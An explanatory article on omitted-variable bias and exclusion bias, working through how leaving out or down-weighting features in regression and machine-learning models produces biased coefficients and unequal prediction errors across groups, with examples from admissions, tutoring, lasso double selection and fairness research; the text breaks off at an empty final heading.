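# Omitted-variable bias and exclusion bias: how dropping or down-weighting features affects groups

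## Features, preprocessing and the meanings of "bias"

Omitted-variable bias is the error in a regression coefficient that results when an analyst leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included variable. Exclusion bias is a related machine-learning term for the systematic error that results when someone removes useful features from the data before training a model. Both can affect some groups more than others, because a feature is seldom equally informative about every group. A feature that hardly changes a model's average accuracy may contain most of the useful information about a smaller group, so removing it causes errors mainly for people in that group.

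Suppose a college admissions office predicts each applicant's first-year grade average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and admits everyone with a prediction of 3.0 or more. For past students, it has a test score, a school grade average, the type of school and the weekly hours of paid work in the last school year. Most applicants had no job, so work hours improve the predictions only a little overall. But for the few who worked twenty hours a week, those hours may explain why their school grades understate what they can do at college.

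### From records to predictions

A model's features are the recorded variables it may use. The outcome is what the office wants to predict, and a past student's label is the outcome recorded for that student. Choosing an outcome takes judgement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, which puts people who live far from work at a disadvantage however well they do the job. A label can also be systematically wrong for some people, as when teachers mark one group more harshly. This is called label bias, and it is hard to detect from the data alone because analysts compute every error against that same label.

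Linear regression is the simplest model for the job. It predicts a grade by adding a constant to the sum of each feature times its coefficient. Training usually picks the constant and coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between prediction and label, a rule that Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) write out in general form in *Bias in Machine Learning*. A person's residual is their actual outcome minus their predicted outcome. A student who is predicted to earn 3.1 but earns 3.4 has a residual of +0.3, an under-prediction.

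That sum covers the pooled records of all groups. If 5% of past students had jobs and the model errs about as much for them as for the rest, their errors make up about 5% of the total. A change that slightly improves predictions for the other 95% can therefore lower the total even if it makes predictions much worse for the students with jobs.

A model with many features can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data and so does well on the students it was trained on but badly on new ones. Analysts therefore hold back some records as test data and judge the finished model on those.

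### What happens before training

Preprocessing is everything the office does to the records before it fits the model. It starts with cleaning, which means correcting impossible values, removing duplicates and deciding what to do about blanks. The office can fill a blank with the column's average, delete the applicant from the sample, or delete the column, which removes that feature for everyone. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 finding by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues that missing values tend to occur in features strongly correlated with protected groups. One reason is that people may withhold information they fear will count against them. A rule such as "drop any column with more than 30% blanks" can therefore remove the features that differ most between groups. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues preferred filling in missing values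 to deletion.

Encoding turns categories into numbers. For example, "type of school" becomes one column of zeros and ones for each type. Analysts often merge rare types into "other", which removes whatever set those types apart.

Scaling puts features on comparable ranges, typically by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) explains that analysts usually standardise in gene studies because activity levels vary by several orders of magnitude from gene to gene. In ordinary linear regression, the choice of scale does not change the predictions. If work is recorded in minutes instead of hours, its coefficient becomes sixty times smaller. Scale matters in models that penalise large coefficients or compare applicants by distance, where a smaller scale can down-weight a feature, reducing its influence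 without deleting it.

The last step is feature selection, choosing which columns the model gets. Guyon and Elisseeff, for example, describe text collections with vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words, which analysts trim to about 15,000 by discarding the most and least frequent words. The choice of features can also change which of two people has the higher predicted value, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

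### Three ways of selecting features

Filter methods score each feature before a model is trained, for instance by its correlation with the outcome, and keep the highest-scoring ones. They are fast, but most score features one at a time, so they can discard a feature that is useless alone but considerably improves predictions when combined with another. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed examples of such features.

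Wrapper methods train the model on different subsets of features and keep the subset that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice analysts add one feature at a time (forward selection) or remove one at a time (backward elimination).

Embedded methods select features during training. A decision tree splits only on features that help it separate the cases, and some penalised regressions set the coefficients of weak features to exactly zero.

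*KGroups* (2026), a paper on feature selection for biological data, rates filters low on both predictive performance and the amount of computation they need, wrappers high on both, and embedded methods in between. This ranking is a rule of thumb at best. Guyon and Elisseeff pointed out that a coarse search sometimes predicts better than a thorough one because the thorough one overfits. All three types are commonly used. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models for surgery, found that 92 studies, 48.4% of those it covered, reported selecting features. Half of the 92 used wrappers and about a third used filters.

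There are good reasons to use fewer features. Fewer features leave less room for overfitting. They also cost less to collect, store and process, which matters a lot when a feature is a laboratory test. A model with six inputs is easier to explain to a rejected applicant than one with six hundred. Collecting fewer features also protects privacy, because a college cannot leak data it never collected. But an analyst can meet all of these aims using pooled data, without looking at any group separately. A feature's signal, meaning how much it improves prediction given the other features, depends on the population in which it is measured, and routine feature selection measures it across all groups combined.

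### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, "bias" describes an estimator, a procedure for calculating some quantity from a sample. An estimator is biased if its results, averaged over many possible samples, differ from the true value. Omitted-variable bias is an example. The term is not a criticism here, and statisticians often accept a little bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample.

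A second meaning of "bias", which comes from educational testing, is systematic error in the predictions for one group. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that in the 1960s T. Anne Cleary called a test biased for a subgroup if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made" for its members. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT over-predicted the grades of Black students, the opposite of what many critics might have expected. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the grades themselves may be more biased than the test, in which case the prediction errors are a misleading measure of the test's bias.

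In public debate, "bias" often has a third meaning, unequal outcomes, as when the college admits a larger share of one group than of another. According to Barr and colleagues, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This definition fits both the second and the third meaning.

A toy version of the admissions model can illustrate the differences between the three meanings of "bias". It has two equally large groups of applicants, A and B, and a single feature, a test score of either 60 or 80. Half of each group has each score. First-year grades average 1.0 + 0.03 × score, so applicants with a 60 average 2.8 and those with an 80 average 3.4. The college admits those with an 80. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

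| What changes | Average estimated slope (true value 0.03) | Average residual, A / B | Share admitted, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office penalises large coefficients | 0.02 | 0 / 0 | 50% / 50% |
| At any given score, B earns 0.2 more than the line and A 0.2 less | 0.03 | −0.2 / +0.2 | 50% / 50% |
| 80% of A but only 40% of B score 80 | 0.03 | 0 / 0 | 80% / 40% |

In the first row the penalty pulls the slope towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. The predictions become 2.9 and 3.3, so the office over-predicts low scorers by 0.1 and under-predicts high scorers by 0.1. Both groups have the same mix of scores, so the errors cancel within each, and the estimator is biased but not against either group. The same people get in as before.

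In the second row, the slope is correct and admission rates are equal, but the model under-predicts group B by 0.2 on average because it omits the group attribute, the variable for membership in A or B. This omission does not bias the slope, because group and score are uncorrelated here. A regression can therefore have no omitted-variable bias in the coefficient of interest and still under-predict or over-predict a group on average.

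In the last row, one line fits both groups and the residuals average zero, but the college admits twice as large a share of group A as of the other group. Whether that is unjust depends on why the scores differ, which the regression cannot show. Mitchell and colleagues draw a general distinction between statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, and societal bias, in which accurate data reflect objectionable social structures.

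### Measuring errors by group

The average residual within a group, or group error, quantifies Cleary's idea. It is useful because it shows the direction of the error, but large errors of opposite sign cancel out. Squared error, the average of the squared residuals, includes those errors without letting them cancel. Within any group it equals the square of the average residual plus the variance of the residuals, so it mixes systematic error with unpredictability. It also doesn't show direction. In the table's second row, the systematic error adds 0.04 to the squared error of both A and B, although the model overpredicts for one group and underpredicts for the other.

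Calibration requires more than an average error of zero. Predictions are calibrated within a group if, among the members who receive a given prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's crime example, 80% of the people with a predicted 80% chance of offending should go on to offend. The penalised model in the first row fails this test in both groups, since applicants with a prediction of 3.3 earn 3.4. Mitchell and colleagues note that, with enough good data and a flexible enough model, predictions can be calibrated within groups without special effort, even if the group attribute is left out, because many features together may reveal who belongs to which group. Calibration can't arise this way if enough of those features are removed.

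The remaining measures need a yes-or-no outcome. Here, success means a first-year average of at least 3.0. Among applicants who would succeed, the true-positive rate is the share the college admits. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed that this rate should be the same in every group and named the condition equal opportunity. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between two groups' true-positive rates. Some researchers, including Barr and colleagues, report the ratio of the two rates instead. The review by Barr and colleagues found 21 studies, published between January 2023 and early March 2024, that measured a model's fairness. Equal opportunity was the most common measure, with 11 uses.

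Suppose that, in the table's last row, 70% of applicants who score 80 would succeed, against 40% of those who score 60. Of every 100 applicants in group A, 64 would succeed and the college admits 56 of them, a true-positive rate of 87.5%. In group B, 52 would succeed and the college admits 28 of them, or 54%. The equal opportunity difference is about 34 percentage points, even though the model is calibrated and has no group error in either group.

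Such conflicts are normal. Mitchell and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and co-authors that risk scores calibrated within groups cannot also have equal averages across groups, both for people who go on to have the outcome and for those who do not. The only exceptions are when the groups have the same underlying rate or the prediction is perfect. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was about this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

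Calculating a true-positive rate requires knowing how rejected applicants would have done, but the college never sees their grades. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It affects the other measures too, because a group's error among enrolled students may be quite different from its error among the applicants the college rejected.

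## Omitted-variable bias in regression

Suppose researchers want to know how much private tutoring raises pupils' exam marks. Pupils with more tutoring tend to come from richer families, and family income also affects marks in other ways, so a regression that leaves out income mixes the two effects. In linear regression, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of this error.

### Deriving the bias

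Let y be a pupil's mark, x the weekly hours of tutoring and z the family's income in units of $10,000. Suppose that marks follow the equation

y = a + bx + cz + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects marks and is unrelated to x and z. The researchers want b, the difference that an extra hour makes among pupils with the same family income. Income is in turn related to tutoring:

z = d₀ + dx + v.

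Here d is the average difference in income between pupils whose tutoring differs by an hour, and v is the part of income unrelated to tutoring. This second equation is the line that a regression of income on tutoring would produce, and it need not describe a cause.

Researchers without income data can only regress y on x. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what they will estimate:

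y = (a + cd₀) + (b + cd)x + (u + cv).

The new error term, u + cv, is unrelated to x, so the slope on tutoring is b + cd instead of b. The omitted-variable bias is cd.

For example, let b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0.5. An extra hour of tutoring adds one mark, and an extra $10,000 of family income adds two. Pupils with an extra hour of tutoring also have, on average, $5,000 more in family income, which adds another mark. They therefore score two marks higher on average, and a regression that omits income gives a slope of 2, double the true effect.

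The two conditions in the definition of omitted-variable bias follow from the product cd. If the omitted variable does not affect the outcome, c is zero, and if it is uncorrelated with the included variable, d is zero, as in the toy admissions model. Otherwise, the signs of c and d determine the direction of the bias:

| | z rises with x (d > 0) | z falls as x rises (d < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **z raises y (c > 0)** | Slope too high | Slope too low |
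| **z lowers y (c < 0)** | Slope too low | Slope too high |

A slope that is too high is too far towards the positive end of the scale, so it may make a negative effect look weaker than it is. Mustard (2003), in *Reexamining Criminal Behavior*, found this in research on crime. Many studies had regressed crime rates on arrest rates to see whether punishment deters crime, but left out conviction rates and time served. Using fuller data, Mustard found that arrest rates were negatively correlated with both. Convictions should reduce crime, so c and d are both negative and the bias is positive, which pulls a negative arrest effect towards zero. Mustard concluded that earlier studies had understated the effects of arrest rates "by as much as 50%". In the worst case, a true arrest effect of −1.0 would have appeared as about −0.5. Conviction rates had significant explanatory power in these regressions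 but sentence lengths did not, so convictions are probably the more important omission.

Omitted-variable bias can be large. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, reanalysed data on 9,915 American households to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan, affects total wealth. With no other variables in the regression, eligible households were on average $35,670 wealthier than ineligible ones. Adding 167 controls (features included to hold them fixed) for income, age, education and similar characteristics cut the difference by about four-fifths, to $6,752, although the true effect is unknown.

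### With several features

Most regressions have more than one feature, and the general result needs matrices. Let X be a table with a row for each pupil and a column for each included feature, plus a column of ones for the constant. If the truth is y = Xβ + zδ + u, ordinary least squares without z gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz δ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀu.

The last term averages to zero over many samples, so the middle term is the bias. The expression (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz gives the coefficients from regressing the omitted variable on all the included ones. Each included feature's coefficient is therefore off by δ times that feature's coefficient in this second regression, just as the slope on tutoring was off by c times d.

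The bias in a feature's coefficient therefore depends on how z relates to that feature given the other features, and simple correlations can mislead. Suppose two included features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while z has a correlation of 0.5 with the first and none with the second. If all variables are standardized, regressing z on both features gives coefficients of 0.67 and −0.33. Leaving out z therefore biases the second feature's coefficient too, even though z and that feature are uncorrelated.

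The condition about correlation does not apply to many nonlinear models, including logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Thiem (2010), in *Omitted Variable Bias*, an interactive demonstration, notes that coefficients in such models may be biased even if the omitted variable is unrelated to the included ones. Suppose the log-odds of passing an exam equal x + z, where x is 0 or 1 and z is −2 for half the pupils and +2 for the other half, regardless of x. Among pupils with x = 0, 50% pass. Among those with x = 1, 61% pass, the average of 27% and 95%. A logistic regression on x alone therefore gives x a coefficient of 0.45, less than half the true value of 1.

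### Why more data does not help

A larger sample reduces random error, but the bias cd does not depend on the number of records. In the tutoring example, suppose that x, u and v all have a standard deviation of 1. With 16 pupils, a typical 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.8 to 3.2, which includes the true effect of 1. With 10,000 pupils, it runs from 1.96 to 2.04, which excludes the true effect, so the researchers would be more certain of a wrong estimate.

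Analysts will not find omitted-variable bias by inspecting the residuals, because least squares always produces residuals that are uncorrelated with the included features, whether or not a relevant variable is missing.

The slope of 2 is still right for some purposes. If tutoring is the only feature available, this slope gives the most accurate linear predictions of marks, because tutoring serves as a proxy for income. Those predictions become less accurate if the link between tutoring and income changes, or for a group in which the link is different. The slope may also be the right answer to another causal question. If z were something that tutoring improves, such as confidence, b + cd would be tutoring's total effect, including the part that works through confidence.

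### How automatic selection creates the bias

Omitted-variable bias can also arise when researchers have data on a variable but a selection procedure discards it. A common procedure is the lasso, a regression that minimises the average squared residual plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and analysts often drop the corresponding features and refit the model with the rest.

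Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2013), in a *Supplementary Appendix* to one of their earlier papers, explain the problem using the case of a single control variable. In that case, the lasso works much like a strict significance test, dropping the control if its estimated coefficient is small compared with the standard error, the typical random error of the estimate.

Suppose x has no effect on y in a dataset of 10,000 records. The control z has a true coefficient of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.9 with x, and all three variables have a standard deviation of about 1. Because x and z are so highly correlated, the data contain little information about their separate effects, and the standard error of z's coefficient is 0.023. In a sample of this size, the strict test keeps z only if its estimated coefficient is at least 3.9 standard errors from zero, so it drops z about 98% of the time. Even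 the usual 5% significance test would drop z more often than not. Dropping z is sensible for prediction, because including it reduces the average squared error by only 0.03%.

Dropping z badly biases the coefficient on x. Without z, the estimated slope averages 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, with a standard error of only 0.010. An analyst would report a highly significant effect of a variable that has none, and the 95% confidence interval would include the true value of zero only about one time in twenty. The high correlation between x and z makes z harder to detect and also increases the bias from omitting it.

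### Double selection

The earlier paper, *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls* (2012), proposes a remedy called post-double-selection. To estimate the effect of x on y with many possible controls, the analyst does the following:

1. Run a lasso that predicts x from the controls, and note which controls it keeps.
2. Run a second lasso that predicts y from the controls, without x, and note which it keeps.
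3. Regress y on x and every control that either lasso kept, using ordinary least squares. The analyst may add other controls that seem important, provided these don't greatly outnumber the selected ones.

In the example above, the first step would keep z, because z predicts x very well. The final estimate would then centre on the true value of zero. Its standard error would be 0.023 instead of 0.010, so the analyst would lose some apparent precision.

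Double selection drops a control only if it is weak in both regressions. The resulting bias is roughly the product of two small numbers, and it shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows. This guarantee depends on sparsity, the assumption that a few of the candidate controls, not known in advance, are enough to adjust for nearly all the confounding.

Belloni and colleagues applied double selection to a 2001 study by Donohue and Levitt, which had linked legal abortion to later falls in crime. The original study used eight controls. Double selection selected between eight and fourteen from a much larger set, depending on the type of crime, and the most important was each state's initial abortion rate. With these controls in the regression, the estimated effect of abortion became too imprecise to separate from that of other persistent differences between states. This shows how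 much the result depended on the choice of controls, but it does not refute the original claim.

### When both selections miss

Double selection fails if both lassos miss the same control. To see how often this happens, Wüthrich and Zhu simulated samples of 500 records with 200 candidate controls, of which only five mattered. Those five affected both x and y, always with a coefficient of 1, and the true effect of x was zero. The simulations differed only in how much the controls varied from record to record:

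| Standard deviation of the controls | Relevant controls selected | Double-selection estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Almost always none | Small bias |
| 0.15 | Almost always none | Large bias relative to its random variation |
| 0.30 | Varies between samples | Biased and more variable |
| 0.50 | Almost always all five | About right |

The bias formula accounts for the first two rows. With all five controls missing, the bias is 0.012 in the first row and 0.10 in the second, while the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.045 in both. Missing controls are a problem when they vary a moderate amount, because those that hardly vary do little harm and those that vary a lot are easy to detect.

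Larger samples shift the range of standard deviations where this bias is a problem, but they don't eliminate it. With 10,000 records and 4,000 candidates, the lassos found all five controls at a standard deviation of 0.15 but still missed them at 0.05. The bias at 0.05 was again 0.012, now larger than the estimate's standard deviation of 0.010.

Results also depended heavily on the size of the penalty. With a widely recommended setting, the bias reached twice the standard deviation in samples of 200 and was still about equal to it in samples of 1,000. A penalty 50% higher produced biases of more than four standard deviations in the smaller samples. Halving the penalty worked well when x had no effect, but caused bias in other simulations where x had an effect. Wüthrich and Zhu found no simple rule for choosing the penalty.

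Low variation is common in real data, especially in columns that mark a rare category. A zero-or-one column that equals one for 1% of records has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Wüthrich and Zhu studied a case where all the relevant controls vary this little and have coefficients of up to 0.5, half the standard deviation of the noise. They proved that with 10,000 records, 4,000 candidate controls and otherwise favourable conditions, a lasso has at least a 97% chance of missing every relevant control. Standardising the columns first doesn't help, because it shrinks the coefficients in the same proportion as it increases the variation.

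The problem also appeared in real data on 30,002 Black and white American children born between 1959 and 1965. The variable of interest was race, and the outcome was a test score at age seven. The average gap between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations without controls and 0.67 with all 78 controls. On the full data, double selection gave almost the same answer as using every control. Wüthrich and Zhu then drew random subsamples of up to 1,600 children. With the higher penalty, the bias was about as large as the estimate's standard deviation even in the largest subsamples, but with the halved penalty there was almost none.

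These results are consistent with the theory behind double selection, which describes what happens as samples become very large. But an analyst with one finite sample can't tell whether it is large enough. Wüthrich and Zhu suggest raising the penalty to see whether the estimate moves, and adding controls that earlier research shows to be important. When there are fewer controls than records, they consider ordinary least squares on all the controls, without selection, a good alternative if the standard errors are designed for that situation. In their simulations, this removed the bias but made confidence intervals somewhat wider.

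### Adding some of the missing variables

Using every available control prevents mistakes in choosing among them, but the available controls are rarely all the relevant ones. When some are missing, adding another relevant control may increase or decrease omitted-variable bias, and researchers usually can't know which. Clarke (2005) argued in *The Phantom Menace* that "nothing in the mathematics of regression analysis" supports the expectation that adding it will reduce the bias.

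In the tutoring example, richer pupils get more tutoring and higher marks, so leaving out income biases the slope upwards. But pupils who have struggled at school may also get more tutoring, and they get lower marks, so leaving out earlier difficulties biases it downwards. Suppose all variables are standardised and the true effect of tutoring is 0.30. Income raises tutoring by 0.5 and marks by 0.4, while earlier difficulties raise tutoring by 0.5 and lower marks by 0.3. Income and earlier difficulties are unrelated.

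| Controls in the regression | Estimated effect of tutoring | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Income only | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Income and earlier difficulties | 0.30 | 0 |

With no controls, the two biases are +0.20 and −0.15 and nearly cancel out. Adding income removes the first, so it no longer offsets the second. It also worsens the second from −0.15 to −0.20, an effect that Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, call bias amplification. This happens because tutoring varies less among pupils with the same family income, and earlier difficulties account for a larger share of the remaining variation. A poor measure of income would lead to less bias here. If half the variance in recorded income were measurement error, their formula gives a bias of only −0.06.

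Steiner and Kim also worked out when adding a control increases the total bias, for the case of two unrelated missing variables. If the two biases have opposite signs, adding one variable always increases the total when the other's bias is at least half as large. If they have the same sign, adding one usually helps unless it nearly determines x. When the control's correlation with x is 0.9, the total grows if the remaining bias is more than about a quarter as large as the one removed. At a correlation of 0.1, the remaining bias would have to be about a hundred times as large. Clarke's objection is therefore strongest where researchers have reason to suspect missing variables whose biases have opposite signs. Clarke, Kenkel and Rueda (2016) reported that such conditions are not rare in actual data.

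Controls can affect precision as well as bias. In *The Phantom Menace of Omitted Variables. A Comment*, Vance and Ritter (2012) pointed out that adding a control can make the estimate more precise, especially if the control is only weakly correlated with x, and thought this reason enough to include it. Clarke replied in *More Phantom Than Menace* (2012) that a gain in precision is unlikely and not worth the trade-offs.

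In published research, adding controls often makes an estimated effect larger. Lenz and Sahn's supplement to *Achieving Statistical Significance with Control Variables and without Transparency* (2020) covers the main finding of each of 64 political science articles. About half of the control variables (51%) increased the size of the main estimate, and in a quarter of the articles the result was statistically significant only with controls. Researchers may have chosen the controls that gave them a publishable result, but a larger estimate may also be closer to the truth, as when Mustard added conviction rates and the effect of arrests grew.

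## How a missing variable produces errors for one group

A biased coefficient is a problem for researchers who want to know what tutoring achieves. It may not matter to a school that only wants to predict marks, because without income data the biased slope gives the best linear predictions available for pupils as a whole. Predictions can still be too high on average for one group and too low for another, whether or not the coefficient is biased.

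### A formula for the group error

In the tutoring example, marks are y = a + bx + cz + u and family income is z = d₀ + dx + v, where v is the part of income that tutoring hours (x) do not predict. A regression that omits income predicts (a + cd₀) + (b + cd)x, which leaves the residual

y − ŷ = u + cv.

Averaging this within a group in which u averages zero gives

group error = c × (the group's average v).

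Over the pooled data v averages zero, but within a group it need not. A group's average v equals

(group's average z − overall average z) − d × (group's average x − overall average x).

The first bracket is the difference between the group's average income and the overall average. The second part is how much of that difference tutoring hours would predict. A group error therefore arises when a group is richer or poorer than its tutoring hours would predict. The coefficient is biased under a different condition, that income and tutoring are correlated in the pooled data, and either condition can hold without the other.

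When the model has more features, v is the part of z left over after regressing z on all of them. Adding a feature that helps predict z usually makes v smaller, but it may not bring every group's average v closer to zero.

Because v averages zero overall, the group errors cancel out when weighted by group size. If the model over-predicts for 80% of pupils, it must under-predict for the other 20% by four times as much on average. For a group of 5%, the ratio is 19 to 1. The pooled average residual is zero in every case, so checking it doesn't reveal the group errors.

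### Three versions of the tutoring example

Suppose 80% of pupils belong to group A and 20% to group B, and marks follow y = x + 2z exactly. Income is in units of $10,000, measured from group A's average.

In the first version, a school allots tutoring by lottery, so x is unrelated to both income and group. Families in B are on average $10,000 richer, so z averages 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.2 overall. Since d is zero, the slope on tutoring is correct. But v averages −0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. Doubling these gives the group errors, so on average the model over-predicts A by 0.4 marks and under-predicts B by 1.6.

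Now suppose parents pay for tutoring, and z = 0.5x + v, with v averaging zero in both groups. Pupils in B get two more hours a week than those in A, and their families are again $10,000 richer. The slope on tutoring is now 2, twice its true value. But the average error is zero in both groups, because the extra tutoring in B correctly predicts the extra income.

An omitted variable can cause group errors even when its average is the same in both groups, as a third version of the example shows. Families in A and B have the same average income, but B's pupils get 2.5 more hours of tutoring because their school offers free sessions. Within each group, an extra hour still goes with $5,000 more income, and the standard deviation of tutoring is one hour. In the pooled data, the free sessions weaken the link between tutoring and income, so d falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the slope is 1.5. The model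 over-predicts the marks of B's pupils because its slope links their extra hours to higher family income, which they don't have.

| How pupils get tutoring | Average income, A / B | Average tutoring, A / B | Slope on tutoring (true value 1) | Group error, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 0 / 1 | equal | 1 | −0.4 / +1.6 |
| Parents pay | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Parents pay, but B also has free sessions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 / −1.0 |

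An analyst who checks only whether groups differ on a feature before deleting it would be wrong about two of these three cases. The check would flag the second, where the groups differ on income but deleting it causes no group error. It would miss the third, where deleting the feature causes a group error even though the groups don't differ on it.

### Losing precision without an average error

An omission can do harm even when the group error is zero. Suppose that in the second version, where parents pay, v has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so families with the same amount of tutoring differ more in income in B than in A. Without income in the model, residuals have a standard deviation of one mark in A and three marks in B. The average squared error is 1 in A and 9 in B, although the average residual is zero in both.

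Such errors matter when predictions guide decisions. If the school offers an advanced class to pupils with a predicted mark of at least 2, it turns away everyone with no tutoring, because their predicted mark is 0. If v follows a normal distribution, about 25% of these pupils in group B would have scored 2 or more, compared with 2% in group A. Among pupils with two hours of tutoring, who all get a place, the same percentages of each group score below 2. Including income in the model would have prevented all these mistakes.

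Research on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that the US Employment Service used with job seekers, also found different patterns for average error and precision. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* compares test scores with job performance ratings in 72 studies, covering 6,290 Black and 11,923 "nonminority" employees. An equation fitted to both groups together did not generally under-predict the ratings of Black employees. It typically over-predicted ratings by 0.13 standard deviations for those whose scores were average for their group.

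The average correlation between scores and ratings was 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for the others. Squaring these correlations shows that the test accounted for only about 1.4% and 3.6% of the variation in ratings. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black employees was 0.03 or less. The test therefore did very little to identify which Black applicants would do well, even though its average errors, if anything, favored them. Since Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower on average, selecting by score would have excluded many of them for a very modest gain in performance.

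Most of the ratings came from supervisors, so label bias may have affected both findings. The National Academies cite a review of 74 studies in which white raters scored the average white employee above 64% of Black employees, while Black raters scored the average Black employee above 67% of white employees. A follow-up review found equally large racial differences in more objective measures of performance, which suggests that raters' prejudice did not fully explain the differences in ratings.

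### Omission as infinite noise

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proved that a model can have different errors for two groups even when neither has the disadvantages often used to explain the difference, such as fewer records, noisier features or biased labels. The proof assumes unlimited data, correct labels, the same linear relationship in both groups and the same amount of random noise in everyone's features.

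Deleting a feature is an extreme case of adding noise. If someone adds a small random number to each family's recorded income, the column remains useful. If the random numbers run into the billions, the column contains practically no information about income, and a regression gives it a coefficient close to zero, which has the same effect as deleting it.

To describe what noise does to several features at once, Khani and Liang use a matrix called Λ (lambda). Let T be the covariance matrix of the true features, which lists their variances and how they vary together, and let N be the covariance matrix of the noise. Then

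Λ = (T + N)⁻¹N.

With a single feature, Λ is the share of the recorded variance that is noise. It is 0 for a perfect measurement and approaches 1 as the noise grows. Least squares on the noisy features estimates the true coefficients β as (I − Λ)β, where I is the identity matrix, so the estimates are off by −Λβ.

For tutoring and income, β = (b, c). If tutoring has no noise and the noise in income becomes infinite, Λβ becomes (−cd, c). Subtracting this vector from β gives a coefficient of b + cd on tutoring and 0 on income, as in the regression that omits income.

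Their Proposition 1 covers models without the group attribute. Let Δμ be the list of differences between the two groups' averages on the true features. The difference between the two group errors is then

|(Λβ)ᵀΔμ|.

The formula multiplies each entry of Λβ by the groups' difference on that feature and adds up the results. When income is missing, the sum, ignoring its sign, is c × (difference in average z − d × difference in average x), which equals c times the difference in average v. The formula for infinite noise therefore agrees with the group-error formula above. In the lottery version, the difference is 2 marks, from −0.4 to +1.6. Λβ determines both the coefficient bias and the group errors, but only the group errors also depend on how the groups differ.

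Proposition 1 also gives the difference in average squared error:

|(Λβ)ᵀΔΣ(Λβ) − (p_B − p_A)((Λβ)ᵀΔμ)²|.

Here ΔΣ is the difference between the groups' covariance matrices, and p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. The first term reflects lost precision, which affects the group whose missing information varies more. The second term reflects group size. In the lottery version, if income varies equally within both groups, the first term is zero and the second makes B's squared error 2.4 higher than A's. If the groups were the same size, their errors would be −1 and +1, and their squared errors would be equal.

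Collecting more records does not change this, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number of them. Measuring the missing feature would help, as would measuring a noisy feature several times to estimate the noise and correct for it.

### What happens when the model includes the group attribute

Proposition 2 covers the same situation with the group attribute added as a feature. The regression can now give each group its own constant, so the average residual is zero in both groups. In the lottery version, the attribute gets a coefficient of 2, which is the average effect of B's extra income. The model predicts x for pupils in A and x + 2 for pupils in B.

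Including the group attribute corrects the average prediction for each group but not the errors for individuals. For example, two pupils without tutoring, one from each group, whose families both have an income of z = 1, will both score 2. The model predicts 2 for the pupil in B but 0 for the pupil in A, because it uses the group's average income in place of the family's own. Without the group attribute, it would predict 0.4 for both.

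Khani and Liang call a difference between the groups' average errors a statistical loss discrepancy. A counterfactual loss discrepancy is a difference in error that depends only on group membership, between people with identical true features. If the model includes the group attribute, the counterfactual discrepancy in residuals equals the size of the attribute's coefficient. Adding the attribute therefore replaces one kind of unequal error with another, even where the law permits its use. Any difference in squared error due to unequal variation within the groups also remains, because knowing a group's average income doesn't help to tell its members apart.

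Adding the group attribute can also make a coefficient more biased. In the version with free sessions, adding it removes both group errors but raises the slope on tutoring from 1.5 to 2, further from the true value of 1, because the regression then compares pupils only within their own group, where tutoring is more closely related to income. Including the attribute here helps an analyst who wants accurate group averages but hurts one who wants to estimate the effect of tutoring, at least when income is unavailable.

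Including the group attribute has a further drawback when the groups change. Suppose incomes in group A rise until they match those in B. In the lottery version, the old model without the attribute now makes the same large error for both groups, under-predicting each by 1.6 marks. The old model with the attribute is right about B but under-predicts A by 2 marks, because the attribute's coefficient still reflects the earlier difference in incomes.

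Retraining on new data removes this difference only gradually. Khani and Liang showed that if the training data consist of one old batch and K new batches of the same size, the gap shrinks to roughly 1/(K + 1) of its original size. After nine new batches, about a tenth of the gap would remain. They confirmed the pattern by reweighting real data so that the groups had equal averages. The model without the group attribute had no gap in average residuals from the start, while the other model's gap shrank at about the predicted rate.

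### Tests on real data

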